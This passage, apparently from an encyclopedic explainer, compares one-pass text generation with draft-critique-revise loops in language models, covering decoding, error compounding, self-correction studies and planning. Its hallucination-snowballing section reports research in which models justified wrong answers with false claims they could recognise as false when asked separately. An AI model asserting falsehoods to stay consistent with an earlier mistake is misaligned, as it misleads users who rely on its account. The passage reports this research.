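# Single-Pass Generation and Draft-Critique-Revise Loops in Language Models: Quality, Cost, Speed and Planning

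## What is the difference between writing in one pass and revising a draft?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model can write a text in one pass, from the first word to the last, with no revision afterward. Or it can write a draft, which the same model or another one then criticizes and revises in response to further requests.

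A *call* is one request to a model and the text it returns. A *single pass* is one call whose output no later call checks or rewrites. A *revision loop* is a sequence of calls that draft, criticise and rewrite a text until a stopping rule ends it, such as a fixed number of rounds. A *round* is one critique followed by one rewrite. The loop became popular after Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 criticise and rewrite their own drafts. Each round costs money and takes time, and the new version is not always better.

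### How a model writes from left to right

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

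A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest, here "all", and tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Most systems therefore sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. But the many unlikely tokens together have enough probability that plain sampling occasionally produces a strange sentence. To reduce this, systems usually divide the scores by a number, the *temperature*, before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is almost greedy decoding.

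Whatever the rule, the chosen token joins the text, and the network computes fresh probabilities from the longer text. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77. A model that works this way is *autoregressive*: it writes one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole text is a product of such steps:

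P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, so a good choice at one step can lead to a poor text. Suppose word A has probability 0.6 and word B has 0.4, but the best continuation of A has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of B has 0.9. The best text starting with B is twice as probable as the best text starting with A (0.36 against 0.18), but greedy decoding picks A because A is the more probable first word.

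A model writing in one pass cannot go back, because ordinary decoding can only append tokens, and the vocabulary contains no token that deletes an earlier one. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes each token as "irrevocably appended" to the text. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) presents an experimental model whose vocabulary includes actions that move a cursor and delete a token. When the model has just typed a word twice by mistake, it deletes the repeat with a probability of about 0.86. However, it is very small by current standards, and two of the three AI judges in Diab's tests preferred continuations from an ordinary model of the same size.

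A model that can only append text can still plan ahead. In *latent planning*, the model internally represents words it has not yet written, and this representation shapes the words that come before them. Wyatt and colleagues cite an early example, in which researchers could predict the next two or three tokens from the middle layers of the model GPT-J-6B.

### One email, written once and then revised

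Suppose a user wants a polite 100-word email telling a colleague, Priya, four things: the budget meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday 14 May, it starts at 10:00, it is in Room 204, and she should bring a signed budget form. Both emails in this example are made up. A single pass might produce the following.

> Dear Priya,
>
> I hope you are well. I am writing to let you know that the budget meeting will no longer take place on Tuesday. We have moved it to Thursday 14 May because several people could not attend on the earlier date. The meeting will start at 10:00 in Room 204. Please make sure you are there on time, as we have a great deal to discuss.
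>
> Best regards,
> Tom

This is fluent and mostly right, but it is 71 words long, leaves out the form, and ends with something close to an order. The word "because" caused another problem. The request gave no reason for the move, but once the model had written "because", it could only continue fluently by giving a reason, so it generated one.

A postscript could still have covered the missing form, but the model could have fixed the invented reason only with an awkward correction in the next sentence. The length is hard to get right because the model has to end the text at the right point without having seen the whole. Wyatt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a model asked how many words its own response contains "will almost always miscount".

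In a revision loop, a model call named the *critic* receives the request and the draft and writes a critique. A useful critique of this draft would point out that the form is missing, the text is 29 words short, the reason for the move has no basis in the request, and the last sentence is curt. Another call, the *reviser*, then uses the request, the draft and the critique to write a new version.

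> Dear Priya,
>
> I hope you are well. I am writing to let you know that the budget meeting will no longer take place on Tuesday. We have moved it to Thursday 14 May, and it will start at 10:00 in Room 204. I am sorry for the change of plan, and I hope the new date suits you.
>
> Could you please bring your signed budget form with you? If you cannot come, or if you have any questions about the form, please let me know, and I will be glad to help.
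>
> Thank you for your patience.
>
> Best regards,
> Tom

In a draft-critique-revise loop, the critic and reviser may be the same model or different ones, and each call is still an ordinary left-to-right pass. Unlike in single-pass writing, a complete draft comes before the first word of the new version, so the new version can depend on all of it.

The critic can find some faults with the help of *external checks*, which are feedback from outside the model, such as a word count, a test run of some code or a search result. A few lines of code can count the words exactly, but no program can determine whether the last sentence is polite.

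### Thinking inside one call

Reasoning models can revise within a single call because they write *thinking tokens*, text for their own use, before the answer. In the email example, a model without thinking tokens starts with the "Dear" that Priya will read. A model with them might first list the four facts, draft a version, count its words, drop the invented reason and only then write "Dear". The append-only rule still holds, so the abandoned version stays in the model's context, but it doesn't appear in the email.

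A model can therefore draft and check its work within a single pass, out of the user's sight. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show these tokens to developers but bills them as output. On some models, developers can set the effort level from "none" to "max". OpenAI suggests "none" for jobs where speed matters most, such as voice or classification. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company recommends for most reasoning work, does not support "none", so developers who use it can no longer turn thinking off.

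A draft-critique-revise loop has separate steps, whereas during extended thinking the same model continues in one unbroken context. Between the draft and the critique, a developer can run a word counter, bring in a different model, ask a person, or stop. The critic can also start fresh, with the request and the draft but without the reasoning that led to the draft. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. OpenAI's models can use tools between stretches of thinking, which allows an external check in the middle of a response, and a "pro" mode does more model work behind what the developer sends as one request.

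In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that answered without thinking tokens, so their experiments compare a loop with the weakest kind of single pass. Newer evidence is needed to show whether a loop also beats a single pass by a model that first drafts and checks its answer in thinking tokens. The calls in a loop can also use thinking tokens, in which case the user pays for both the thinking and the loop.

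### The comparison with human writing

Madaan and colleagues present the loop as an imitation of how people write, citing Linda Flower and John R. Hayes. Flower and Hayes's 1981 model divides writing into planning, putting ideas into words, and reviewing, which happen in no fixed order. Mikhaylovskiy (2026) summarises the model in *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, explaining that these activities can interrupt and nest inside one another, and that the text written so far influences what the writer does next.

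A revision loop resembles this in that it separates producing text from judging it, repeats both, and lets the existing draft shape the next one. It arguably fits Hayes's later model better. *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (Hayes, 2012) no longer treats planning and revising as separate components. A written plan is itself a piece of writing, and revising means finding a problem, planning a solution, putting it into words and replacing the old text, so both use the whole writing process. In a loop, the model likewise generates the critique and the rewrite left to right, as it did the draft. Hayes also notes that writers often produce more language than they put on paper, because they edit sentences before writing them down. Thinking tokens are the nearest counterpart to this unwritten language.

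Unlike a model generating text in a single pass, a person can go back to any word at any moment, and people do so constantly. Mikhaylovskiy analysed keystroke logs of 4,992 English essays, which record every insertion, deletion and cursor movement. By the paper's figures, the writers made roughly 213,000 deletions of at least one word, or about 43 per essay, and some 96% of those removed fewer than six words. The logs leave out a lot, such as rereading that leads to no change, but they suggest that writers make small repairs throughout.

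In a typical loop, by contrast, repairs begin only after the draft is complete, and the reviser then writes the whole text out again. The first 33 words of the two emails above are identical, but the model still had to generate them again for the second. To measure the effect of rewriting everything, Diab trained two small models on the same editing examples, one to rewrite whole texts and one to edit with a cursor. The cursor model needed a third of the steps and a third of the time, and scored higher on a standard editing benchmark. The rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone. Developers can also have an ordinary model return only the changed passages, so a full rewrite is common but not required.

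*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts human authors, who pause, plan ahead and revise, with standard language models, which make irrevocable local decisions at each step. The contrast is accurate for individual tokens and for answers written without thinking, but it is too strong for a finished answer that follows thousands of thinking tokens or several rounds of revision.

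### Quality, money and waiting time

Whether revision is worthwhile depends on quality, cost and waiting time. Quality is how well the text does its job, which for the email means getting the facts, length and tone right. Cost depends mainly on *total tokens*, the tokens in all calls combined. Waiting time depends mainly on *path tokens*, the tokens that the system must process one after another to reach the final answer.

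Each step in a loop adds cost because it generates more tokens, and adds waiting time because the critique cannot start until the draft is finished and the revision cannot start until the critique is. *Parallel sampling*, which draws several independent answers to the same question and keeps one by vote, test or judgement, adds cost but little waiting time. Four drafts of the email generated at once use four times the output tokens of one draft but take about as long, apart from the time to choose. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) classes both voting over several answers and self-criticism as self-feedback, but their cost and speed are quite different because no sampled answer builds on another.

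The gap between computation and running time is even larger for models that refine a whole text at once over many passes. Diab compared two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with ordinary autoregressive models of the same size. At 128 passes, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B used about 140 to 150 times as much computation but took only seven to eight times as long, because each pass processes all positions of the text in parallel.

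OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so copying a word from the draft into the revision costs five times as much as reading it. Batch mode, for work that can wait, halves these prices, and Fast mode doubles them. The same revision loop can therefore cost four times as much in Fast mode as in Batch mode.

Revising a draft does not always improve it. The extra tokens help when the model uses them to find and fix a fault, such as the missing form. If the first email had already stated its four facts politely in 100 words, another round would still have required a critique and a full rewrite, and the rewrite might have dropped the room number.

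## Do early errors in a single pass spread to the rest of the text?

In the first draft of the email to Priya, the word "because" committed the model to giving a reason for the move, so it invented one. Researchers call the general problem *exposure bias*. In training, a language model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own words, mistakes included, which it has had little practice doing. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the formal account to Samy Bengio and colleagues, who described in 2015 how small errors can compound this way.

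In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun put the worry into a formula. If every token has the same probability e of taking the text out of the set of correct answers, then a text of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.001. A text of 1,000 tokens then has a 37% chance of being fully correct, and a text of 5,000 tokens has a 0.7% chance. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and every 700 tokens at 0.1%. Training can lower e, but unless e reaches zero, a long enough text will almost certainly contain an error.

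LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, still held this view in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he presented the formula with the condition "assuming independence of errors" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

### Why the formula is too pessimistic

The algebra is correct, but its assumptions are disputed. Miranda identifies three: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and later tokens cannot repair earlier errors.

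The assumption that a model can't repair its errors drew the quickest objection. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong estimate, notice the mistake and reach a correct answer. The chance of a correct result can therefore rise as the text gets longer, which the formula doesn't allow. The objection is strongest where only the final answer counts. In an email, a corrected mistake is still on the page, unless the model made and corrected it in its thinking tokens.

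Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a model in which a text can go off track and return. If the probability of going off track is 0.001 per token and the probability of returning is 0.01 per token, the text has about a 91% chance of being on track after 1,000 tokens and the same chance after 5,000, because departures and returns balance out. Miranda proposes comparing the two models against systems that use a strict checker, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs, but reports no such comparison.

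Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought Gwern's reply missed a deeper difficulty, which is that a model needs to have seen examples of recovery to recover from a mistake. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so models learn to carry on after a slip. Published scientific papers contain few visible mistakes followed by repairs, so a model imitating them might do much worse. Later experiments on self-correction support the view that such training examples matter.

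Arbuzov and colleagues attack the assumption of equal risk. In the email, "Thursday" or "204" could easily be wrong in a way that matters, but the "the" in "in the" hardly could. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. They call such tokens *key tokens* and give them an error rate of their own:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

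Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. If one token in ten is a key token with an error rate of 0.001, and the others never fail, the probability of a correct text is 90% at 1,000 tokens and 61% at 5,000. If every token had an error rate of 0.001, those probabilities would be 37% and 0.7%.

This improvement depends on whether 0.001 is the error rate of the key tokens or the average over all tokens. If it is the average, concentrating the same risk in a tenth of the tokens gives each of them an error rate of 0.01, and the chance that a 1,000-token text is correct is again 37%. Unequal risk helps only if the total risk is also smaller than LeCun's formula assumes. If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues get a gentler curve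 by assuming that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text and perhaps reaches a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 key tokens and an error rate of 0.001, a text of any length would be correct about 90% of the time. A ceiling seems plausible for an essay that defends one thesis, but less so for a reference work in which each page brings new facts. Arbuzov and colleagues present the formula as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data on how accuracy falls with length.

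They also argue that errors cluster. A slip such as an odd synonym doesn't affect the rest of the text, but a wrong key token can change its direction, and the words that follow then build on the mistake. For the same average number of errors, clustering leaves more texts free of error but puts more errors in the texts that have any.

### Tasks in which every step counts

In some tasks, an error in almost any token can make the whole answer wrong. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models on long mechanical tasks: replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models could not use calculators or run code, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

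If errors were independent, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. It fell faster. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 positions depending on the model and the task. The researchers rejected the exponential law for all 19 combinations of model and task that they examined. They described the results with a law in which the error rate per step grows with the length N:

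P(correct) = exp(−β₀ · N · αᴺ⁻¹)

β₀ is the basic error rate, and α is the factor by which each extra step raises it. An α of exactly 1 gives the exponential law back. The fitted values lay between 1.003 and 1.10, which looks small but compounds. With β₀ at 0.001 and α at 1.03, accuracy would be about 81% at 50 steps and 15% at 100, whereas independent errors would leave it at 90% at 100 steps. Other curves with a sharp drop fitted the data equally well, and often better, so the experiment establishes that errors accumulate faster than independently, without settling the exact law or its cause.

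Whatever the cause, splitting a long task into shorter calls can help. Under the same made-up values, two separate calls of 50 steps each would both be right about 65% of the time, against 15% for one call of 100 steps. Hou and colleagues tested splitting on the quantum symbols. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half its answers right rose from about 80 positions to 136 when the model worked in two parts, and to 155 with three. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often made new mistakes when it joined correct parts together, and it showed little reliable gain by the strictest criterion.

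*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026), a theoretical paper, derives an upper limit on the probability of an acceptable text, and this limit falls exponentially as the text gets longer. The probability drops further when earlier errors make later ones more likely. The proof assumes that no later token undoes an error and that each step carries at least some minimum risk of error, which already accounts for much of the decay. The result therefore applies to writing without repair and doesn't show that a model able to correct itself must fail.

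Majumdar's account of how parts of a text depend on one another is more useful for writing. A line of code depends mostly on nearby lines and a few earlier definitions, so many errors stay local. In a poem, rhyme, imagery and tone connect distant lines, so one bad choice can affect the whole. Majumdar's mathematics does not fully prove this contrast, because the bounds for both cases are exponential and the difference between them depends on unknown constants. However, a small measurement on five public datasets gives it some support. Dependence in code and mathematics was mostly between nearby positions, while in news summaries and stories it was weaker but more widely spread.

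Checking a text as the model writes it can keep one error from making later ones more likely. This works well for code, where a program can check brackets and types in an unfinished file, but badly for a poem, since nobody can judge whether a line fits an ending that has not been written. A critic in a revision loop avoids this problem because it reads a complete draft.

Checks can also be wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analysed a procedure that divides a task into steps, checks each result, retries if the check fails, and keeps the first result that passes. If 1% of accepted results are wrong, the chance of getting all 100 steps right can fall to 37%. This is LeCun's formula with steps in place of tokens. More retries do not help, because the procedure never retries a wrong result that has passed the check. In the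 worst case, a 95% chance of getting all 100 steps right requires that fewer than about one accepted result in 2,000 be wrong. A system that can return to earlier results and repair them may reach the same reliability with a higher error rate.

### Hallucination snowballing

These studies measure how accuracy changes with length, but they don't show whether a model that has made a false statement will make further false statements to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions each. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of one-way flights connected two cities.

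The correct answer was "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to every question about senators or flights. A wrong answer would therefore come with a false claim that the researchers could check, such as an invented factor of a prime number. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime and justified this by incorrectly stating that 13 × 745 equals 9677.

The models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network cannot work out such answers in the single step that produces one token, so the model has to guess and then justify the guess to stay coherent. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. When the researchers asked each model about its false claims one at a time in new sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%. For example, GPT-4 rejected its earlier claim that 13 divides 9677. The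 researchers called such claims *snowballed hallucinations* because the model made them to stay consistent with an earlier mistake, even though it had the knowledge to reject them.

Raising the temperature did not help, but asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately, so a mistake in an early reasoning step could snowball just as a mistaken "yes" could. The study used questions that invite a hasty answer, so its error rates do not show how often snowballing happened in ordinary use, even in 2023.

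Work on newer models supports part of this account. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares answers in which a model had stated a fact with answers in which the researchers had replaced that fact. The share with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1% across 106 cases, so what the model wrote early influenced what followed. But the models mostly could not give the correct facts when asked separately, and it made no detectable difference whether the replacement fact was true. Only one of 111 errors met the researchers' test for a model that could otherwise have got the fact right but erred because of its earlier words.

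A model may also begin a wrong answer even when it gives substantial probability to the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines such cases, in which the most likely token came from a wrong answer. This can happen when the right answer's probability is split among several possible openings. Among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, the wrong token's average probability rose from about 0.31 in the smallest models to between 0.49 and 0.57 in the largest. In models without that training, it stayed near 0.3 at every size.

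*How Language Models Fail* (2026) examines whole answers to programming and science questions. In 14 combinations of model and dataset, spanning five model families, the model's uncertainty over an early stretch of text predicted failure better than its uncertainty over the full answer. The researchers call failures of this kind *committed failures*, and they were the most common kind. The result shows that signs of failure often appear early, but it is weaker evidence that early errors cause later ones, since a model may be uncertain from the start because the question is hard.

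### The self-correction blind spot

A model that recognises its false claim in a new session but builds on it in the old one may be reacting to where the claim appears. A chatbot receives a conversation as one text, with markers separating the user's words from the model's. To test the effect of position, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, kept everything else identical, and let the model continue. In the simplest example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the error was "The answer is 3." The model corrected the error when it came from the user, but ended its turn without correcting it when it was in its own answer.

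The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with errors that language models had made themselves. Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that succeeds in 80% of cases with the user's errors and 20% with its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average over 14 open models without thinking tokens was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the ability they needed but were not using it.

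The 64.5% does not measure how often models overlook their own errors in practice. Tsui used planted errors so that a failure to correct them would not simply reflect missing knowledge. When errors that the models had made naturally and left uncorrected appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower limit on what they could have caught, but it suggests that many natural errors come from missing knowledge, which moving the error to a user's message does not supply.

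Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Five common datasets of example conversations contain almost no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", because people prefer to demonstrate polished answers. Datasets generated by reasoning models contain dozens or hundreds of these words per example. When Tsui trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on only 5,306 examples from reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Zhang and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2023 that models train on wrong solutions followed by an apology and a correct solution. Reasoning models, which get much practice revising in their thinking tokens, show little or no blind spot.

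Tsui also compared the internal states of two small models after a user's error and after their own, and found a consistent difference. Shifting their internal states toward those that follow a user's error made the models correct their own errors more often. The word "Wait" also led them to correct errors, but almost entirely without this shift, so at least two mechanisms seem to be involved.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They use one number, ρ, to measure how a disturbance in the network's internal state grows or shrinks from token to token. They predict that a blind spot appears exactly when ρ is at least 1, meaning that disturbances do not die out, and that a word like "Wait" triggers self-correction if its effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

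The argument has serious faults. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect should remove the blind spot. Their proof also ends with the opposite condition, that the effect must be smaller than the threshold. And they treat the model's own error as an internal disturbance but the user's error as text, although in Tsui's experiment both errors were text and only the speaker differed. The training-data explanation fits the evidence better.

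*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why the speaker matters. The researchers planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some conditions they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory store. Models explicitly named and rejected the claim more often when it had one of these outside labels, by 23 to 93 percentage points where the difference was significant. At least one label produced a significant gain in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, and warning the model that its thoughts might contain errors either helped little or hurt.

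The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed, however. The models often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the wrong claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to treat a piece of their own reasoning as a separate statement that they could reject. They call this missing property *addressability*. They tested only 30 problems per combination, all of which the model had initially failed to correct itself on.

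### Showing the model its draft as someone else's text

The simplest way to apply this is to give the critic the draft in a user's message in a new call, without the conversation that produced it. If a person types "check your answer" in the same chat, the draft remains labelled as the model's own. The findings of Chen and colleagues are especially relevant to a critic, which has to point out errors explicitly. If it works out the right date but doesn't mention that the draft has the wrong one, the reviser receives a critique that omits the error.

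The benefit of a new session is less certain for longer texts. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that rises when a review finds more planted errors and falls when it reports other findings. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%. This was better than the 21.7% for a second review in the same session, a statistically significant difference, but not significantly better than the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. The paper's first version claimed a clearer advantage, but the fresh session came first in only one of three runs, and Song later excluded a run whose records could not be verified. The best reviewers found little more than a quarter of the planted errors.

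A critic working in a fresh session should still see the user's request. A critic who saw only the first email to Priya could notice its curt ending, but could not know that the signed form was missing or that the user had given no reason for the move. In Song's experiment, reviewers who also saw the original prompt scored 23.8%, lower than those who saw only the text, but the difference was not quite significant. When a text must meet particular requirements, the critic needs to know them, even if that makes the review slightly less independent.

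The wording that introduces the draft also matters. In the reverse experiment by Chen and colleagues, one model adopted a wrong claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. When the researchers told it to treat the outside claim as true and not to verify it, the rate rose to 70%. A critic told that an expert has already approved a draft may therefore lose much of the benefit of reading it as someone else's work.

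## Can a model plan ahead while writing in one pass?

Some words in a text depend on words that come later. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, and a mystery writer usually has to know the culprit before planting the first clue. A language model writing in one pass produces words in order and cannot change them afterward, so critics often claim that it cannot plan.

Writing in one pass does not rule out planning. The formula in the first section, which multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens, can describe any way of producing text, including that of a writer who decides the ending first. A perfect next-token predictor would give each opening word the same probability that such a writer would. Real models fall short if training does not teach them the right probabilities, or if the network cannot work them out with the computation available for one token.

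### A planning task that models fail to learn

Early evidence against planning came from tasks that models failed. In the 2023 report known as "Sparks of AGI", Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues described GPT-4 failing at some arithmetic, summarising, poetry and story tasks. But a failed poem does not show whether the model never learned to plan it, or learned to plan it but made a mistake while writing.

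Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish slips during writing from a failure to learn which token is right. A system that checks the output and backtracks may be able to repair slips, which the previous section described, because the model still gives the highest probability to the right token at most steps. Checking is much less likely to help if the model never learned which token is right. They built a path-finding puzzle to show that this can happen even on an easy task.

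The puzzle consists of numbers joined by arrows, with several separate chains leaving the same starting number. Here is a small made-up case with three chains:

- 7 → 4 → 31 → 15
- 7 → 22 → 9 → 60
- 7 → 18 → 53 → 2

The prompt lists the nine arrows in random order and asks for the path from 7 to 15. The model has to begin with 4, 22 or 18, and it cannot tell which is right from the arrows leaving 7. Working backwards is easy because only one arrow leads into 15, from 31, and only one leads into 31, from 4, which is reached from 7. A model could trace this route internally and then write it forwards.

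Standard training does not teach models to plan ahead. During training, a model predicts each token of the correct answer while seeing all the correct tokens before it, a method called *teacher forcing*. Once the model sees "7, 4", it can find 31 by looking up the only arrow that leaves 4, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer.

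The shortcut works for every number after the first choice. The model soon predicts those numbers well, and training on them no longer pushes it to learn the backward route. Only the first choice still does, and the model's guess there doesn't improve until every backward step is right. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, training would have to search 100,000 combinations to find the one that works.

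Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 puzzles until the models got the training answers right. On new puzzles of the same shape, accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of chains. This is no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time with two chains and 10% with ten. The result was the same for a small transformer (the type of network behind most chatbots), a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a network with a different design. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that chain to its end almost every time, whatever the goal was.

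Changing the training removed the problem in some cases. When the models learned to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, every step became a lookup, and even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle. A reasoning model could similarly write the path backwards in its thinking tokens, then copy it forwards. The researchers also tried hiding the correct answer behind identical placeholder tokens during training, which made the shortcut impossible. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the models could not learn even the training examples.

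For this puzzle, a checker would still help a model that guesses, because it could reject any path that ends at the wrong number and trigger another attempt. With ten chains, the system would find the right path after about ten attempts on average, without the model having planned it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects writing. Suppose a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, and then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The novelist had to think of the backstory before writing the conflict. A model in training sees both the conflict and the backstory before it predicts the resolution, so it can learn to derive the resolution from them without learning that the author chose the backstory first. It might then write arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings. The researchers did not test this conjecture on stories.

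*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) later narrowed the claim considerably. The experiment used the same kind of puzzle, but the model memorised one fixed set of arrows during training instead of reading them from the prompt. It learned each arrow separately, along with the full paths to some endpoints. It then found the paths to endpoints whose full paths it had never seen, even in very large puzzles. The researchers found that the network had stored the numbers in a kind of map, in which the distance between two numbers reflects how many arrows separate them. Finding a path then resembles moving across the map, which is much easier than chaining lookups.

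Next-token training can therefore produce planning, at least over material the model absorbed in training. The failure occurs with new material in the prompt. If that difference also applies to prose, a model might plan a familiar kind of text well and have more trouble with a report built on twenty facts the user has just supplied. Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that their evidence comes only from symbolic puzzles.

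Researchers have also tried to train models directly to plan ahead. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains a model to run its internal state several steps ahead before it outputs a visible token. This improved results on planning puzzles such as Sudoku, but the training takes a lot of computation. The researchers leave its use in pretraining, the main stage in which models learn from large amounts of text, to future work.

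### Next tokens that are too hard to compute

The computation a standard model does for each token grows only polynomially with the text's length, meaning no faster than some fixed power of that length. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020) shows that such a model cannot capture texts in which the next token takes more computation than that to work out, however much data and computing power went into its training.

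Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Computer scientists know of no fast method for factoring a very large number that is the product of two random primes, so a model that continues such prompts will fail once the numbers are large enough. Yet a program can easily write correct sentences of this kind by first picking two primes and multiplying them. The task is hard only because the product appears in the text before the factors. A critic in a revision loop could multiply the proposed factors and reject a wrong pair, but this is not an efficient way to find the right one.

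*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) considers requirements that apply to a whole text, such as a rhyme scheme, a metre or a fixed ending. Finding the most probable text that fits a metre is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Drawing texts with exactly the right probabilities is also intractable in general, even when the only requirement is a fixed ending at a fixed length. An ordinary model can still write a sonnet, but it reaches only some of the possible sonnets and produces them with skewed probabilities. The worst cases behind these proofs may also be rare in everyday writing.

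Cao and Vempala's main theorem suggests the opposite. They ask whether a model trained only to predict the next token also produces realistic stretches of k tokens. They show that if a test could tell the model's stretches from real ones, it could be used to adjust the model's probabilities and improve its next-token predictions. So if a slightly larger network can no longer improve those predictions by much, no test up to a certain size can tell the model's stretches from real ones. The required network size grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on the length of the document.

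The theorem covers recurrent networks, which read a text while updating a working memory of fixed size, whereas most chatbots use transformers. It also assumes that training finds the best network of a given size. The required size grows modestly with k, but the computing time that the theorem allows grows exponentially or faster. A model might therefore solve a problem such as factoring if it has enough time, but not at normal speed. The theorem explains why next-token training can teach structure that spans many tokens, but it does not guarantee that a chatbot can compute every such structure at normal speed.

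### Information that is present and information that is used

Since theory leaves the question open, researchers have looked for plans inside working models. One method is to train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to use the model's internal state at one position to predict a word the model will write later. The early GPT-J-6B result in the first section came from this method.

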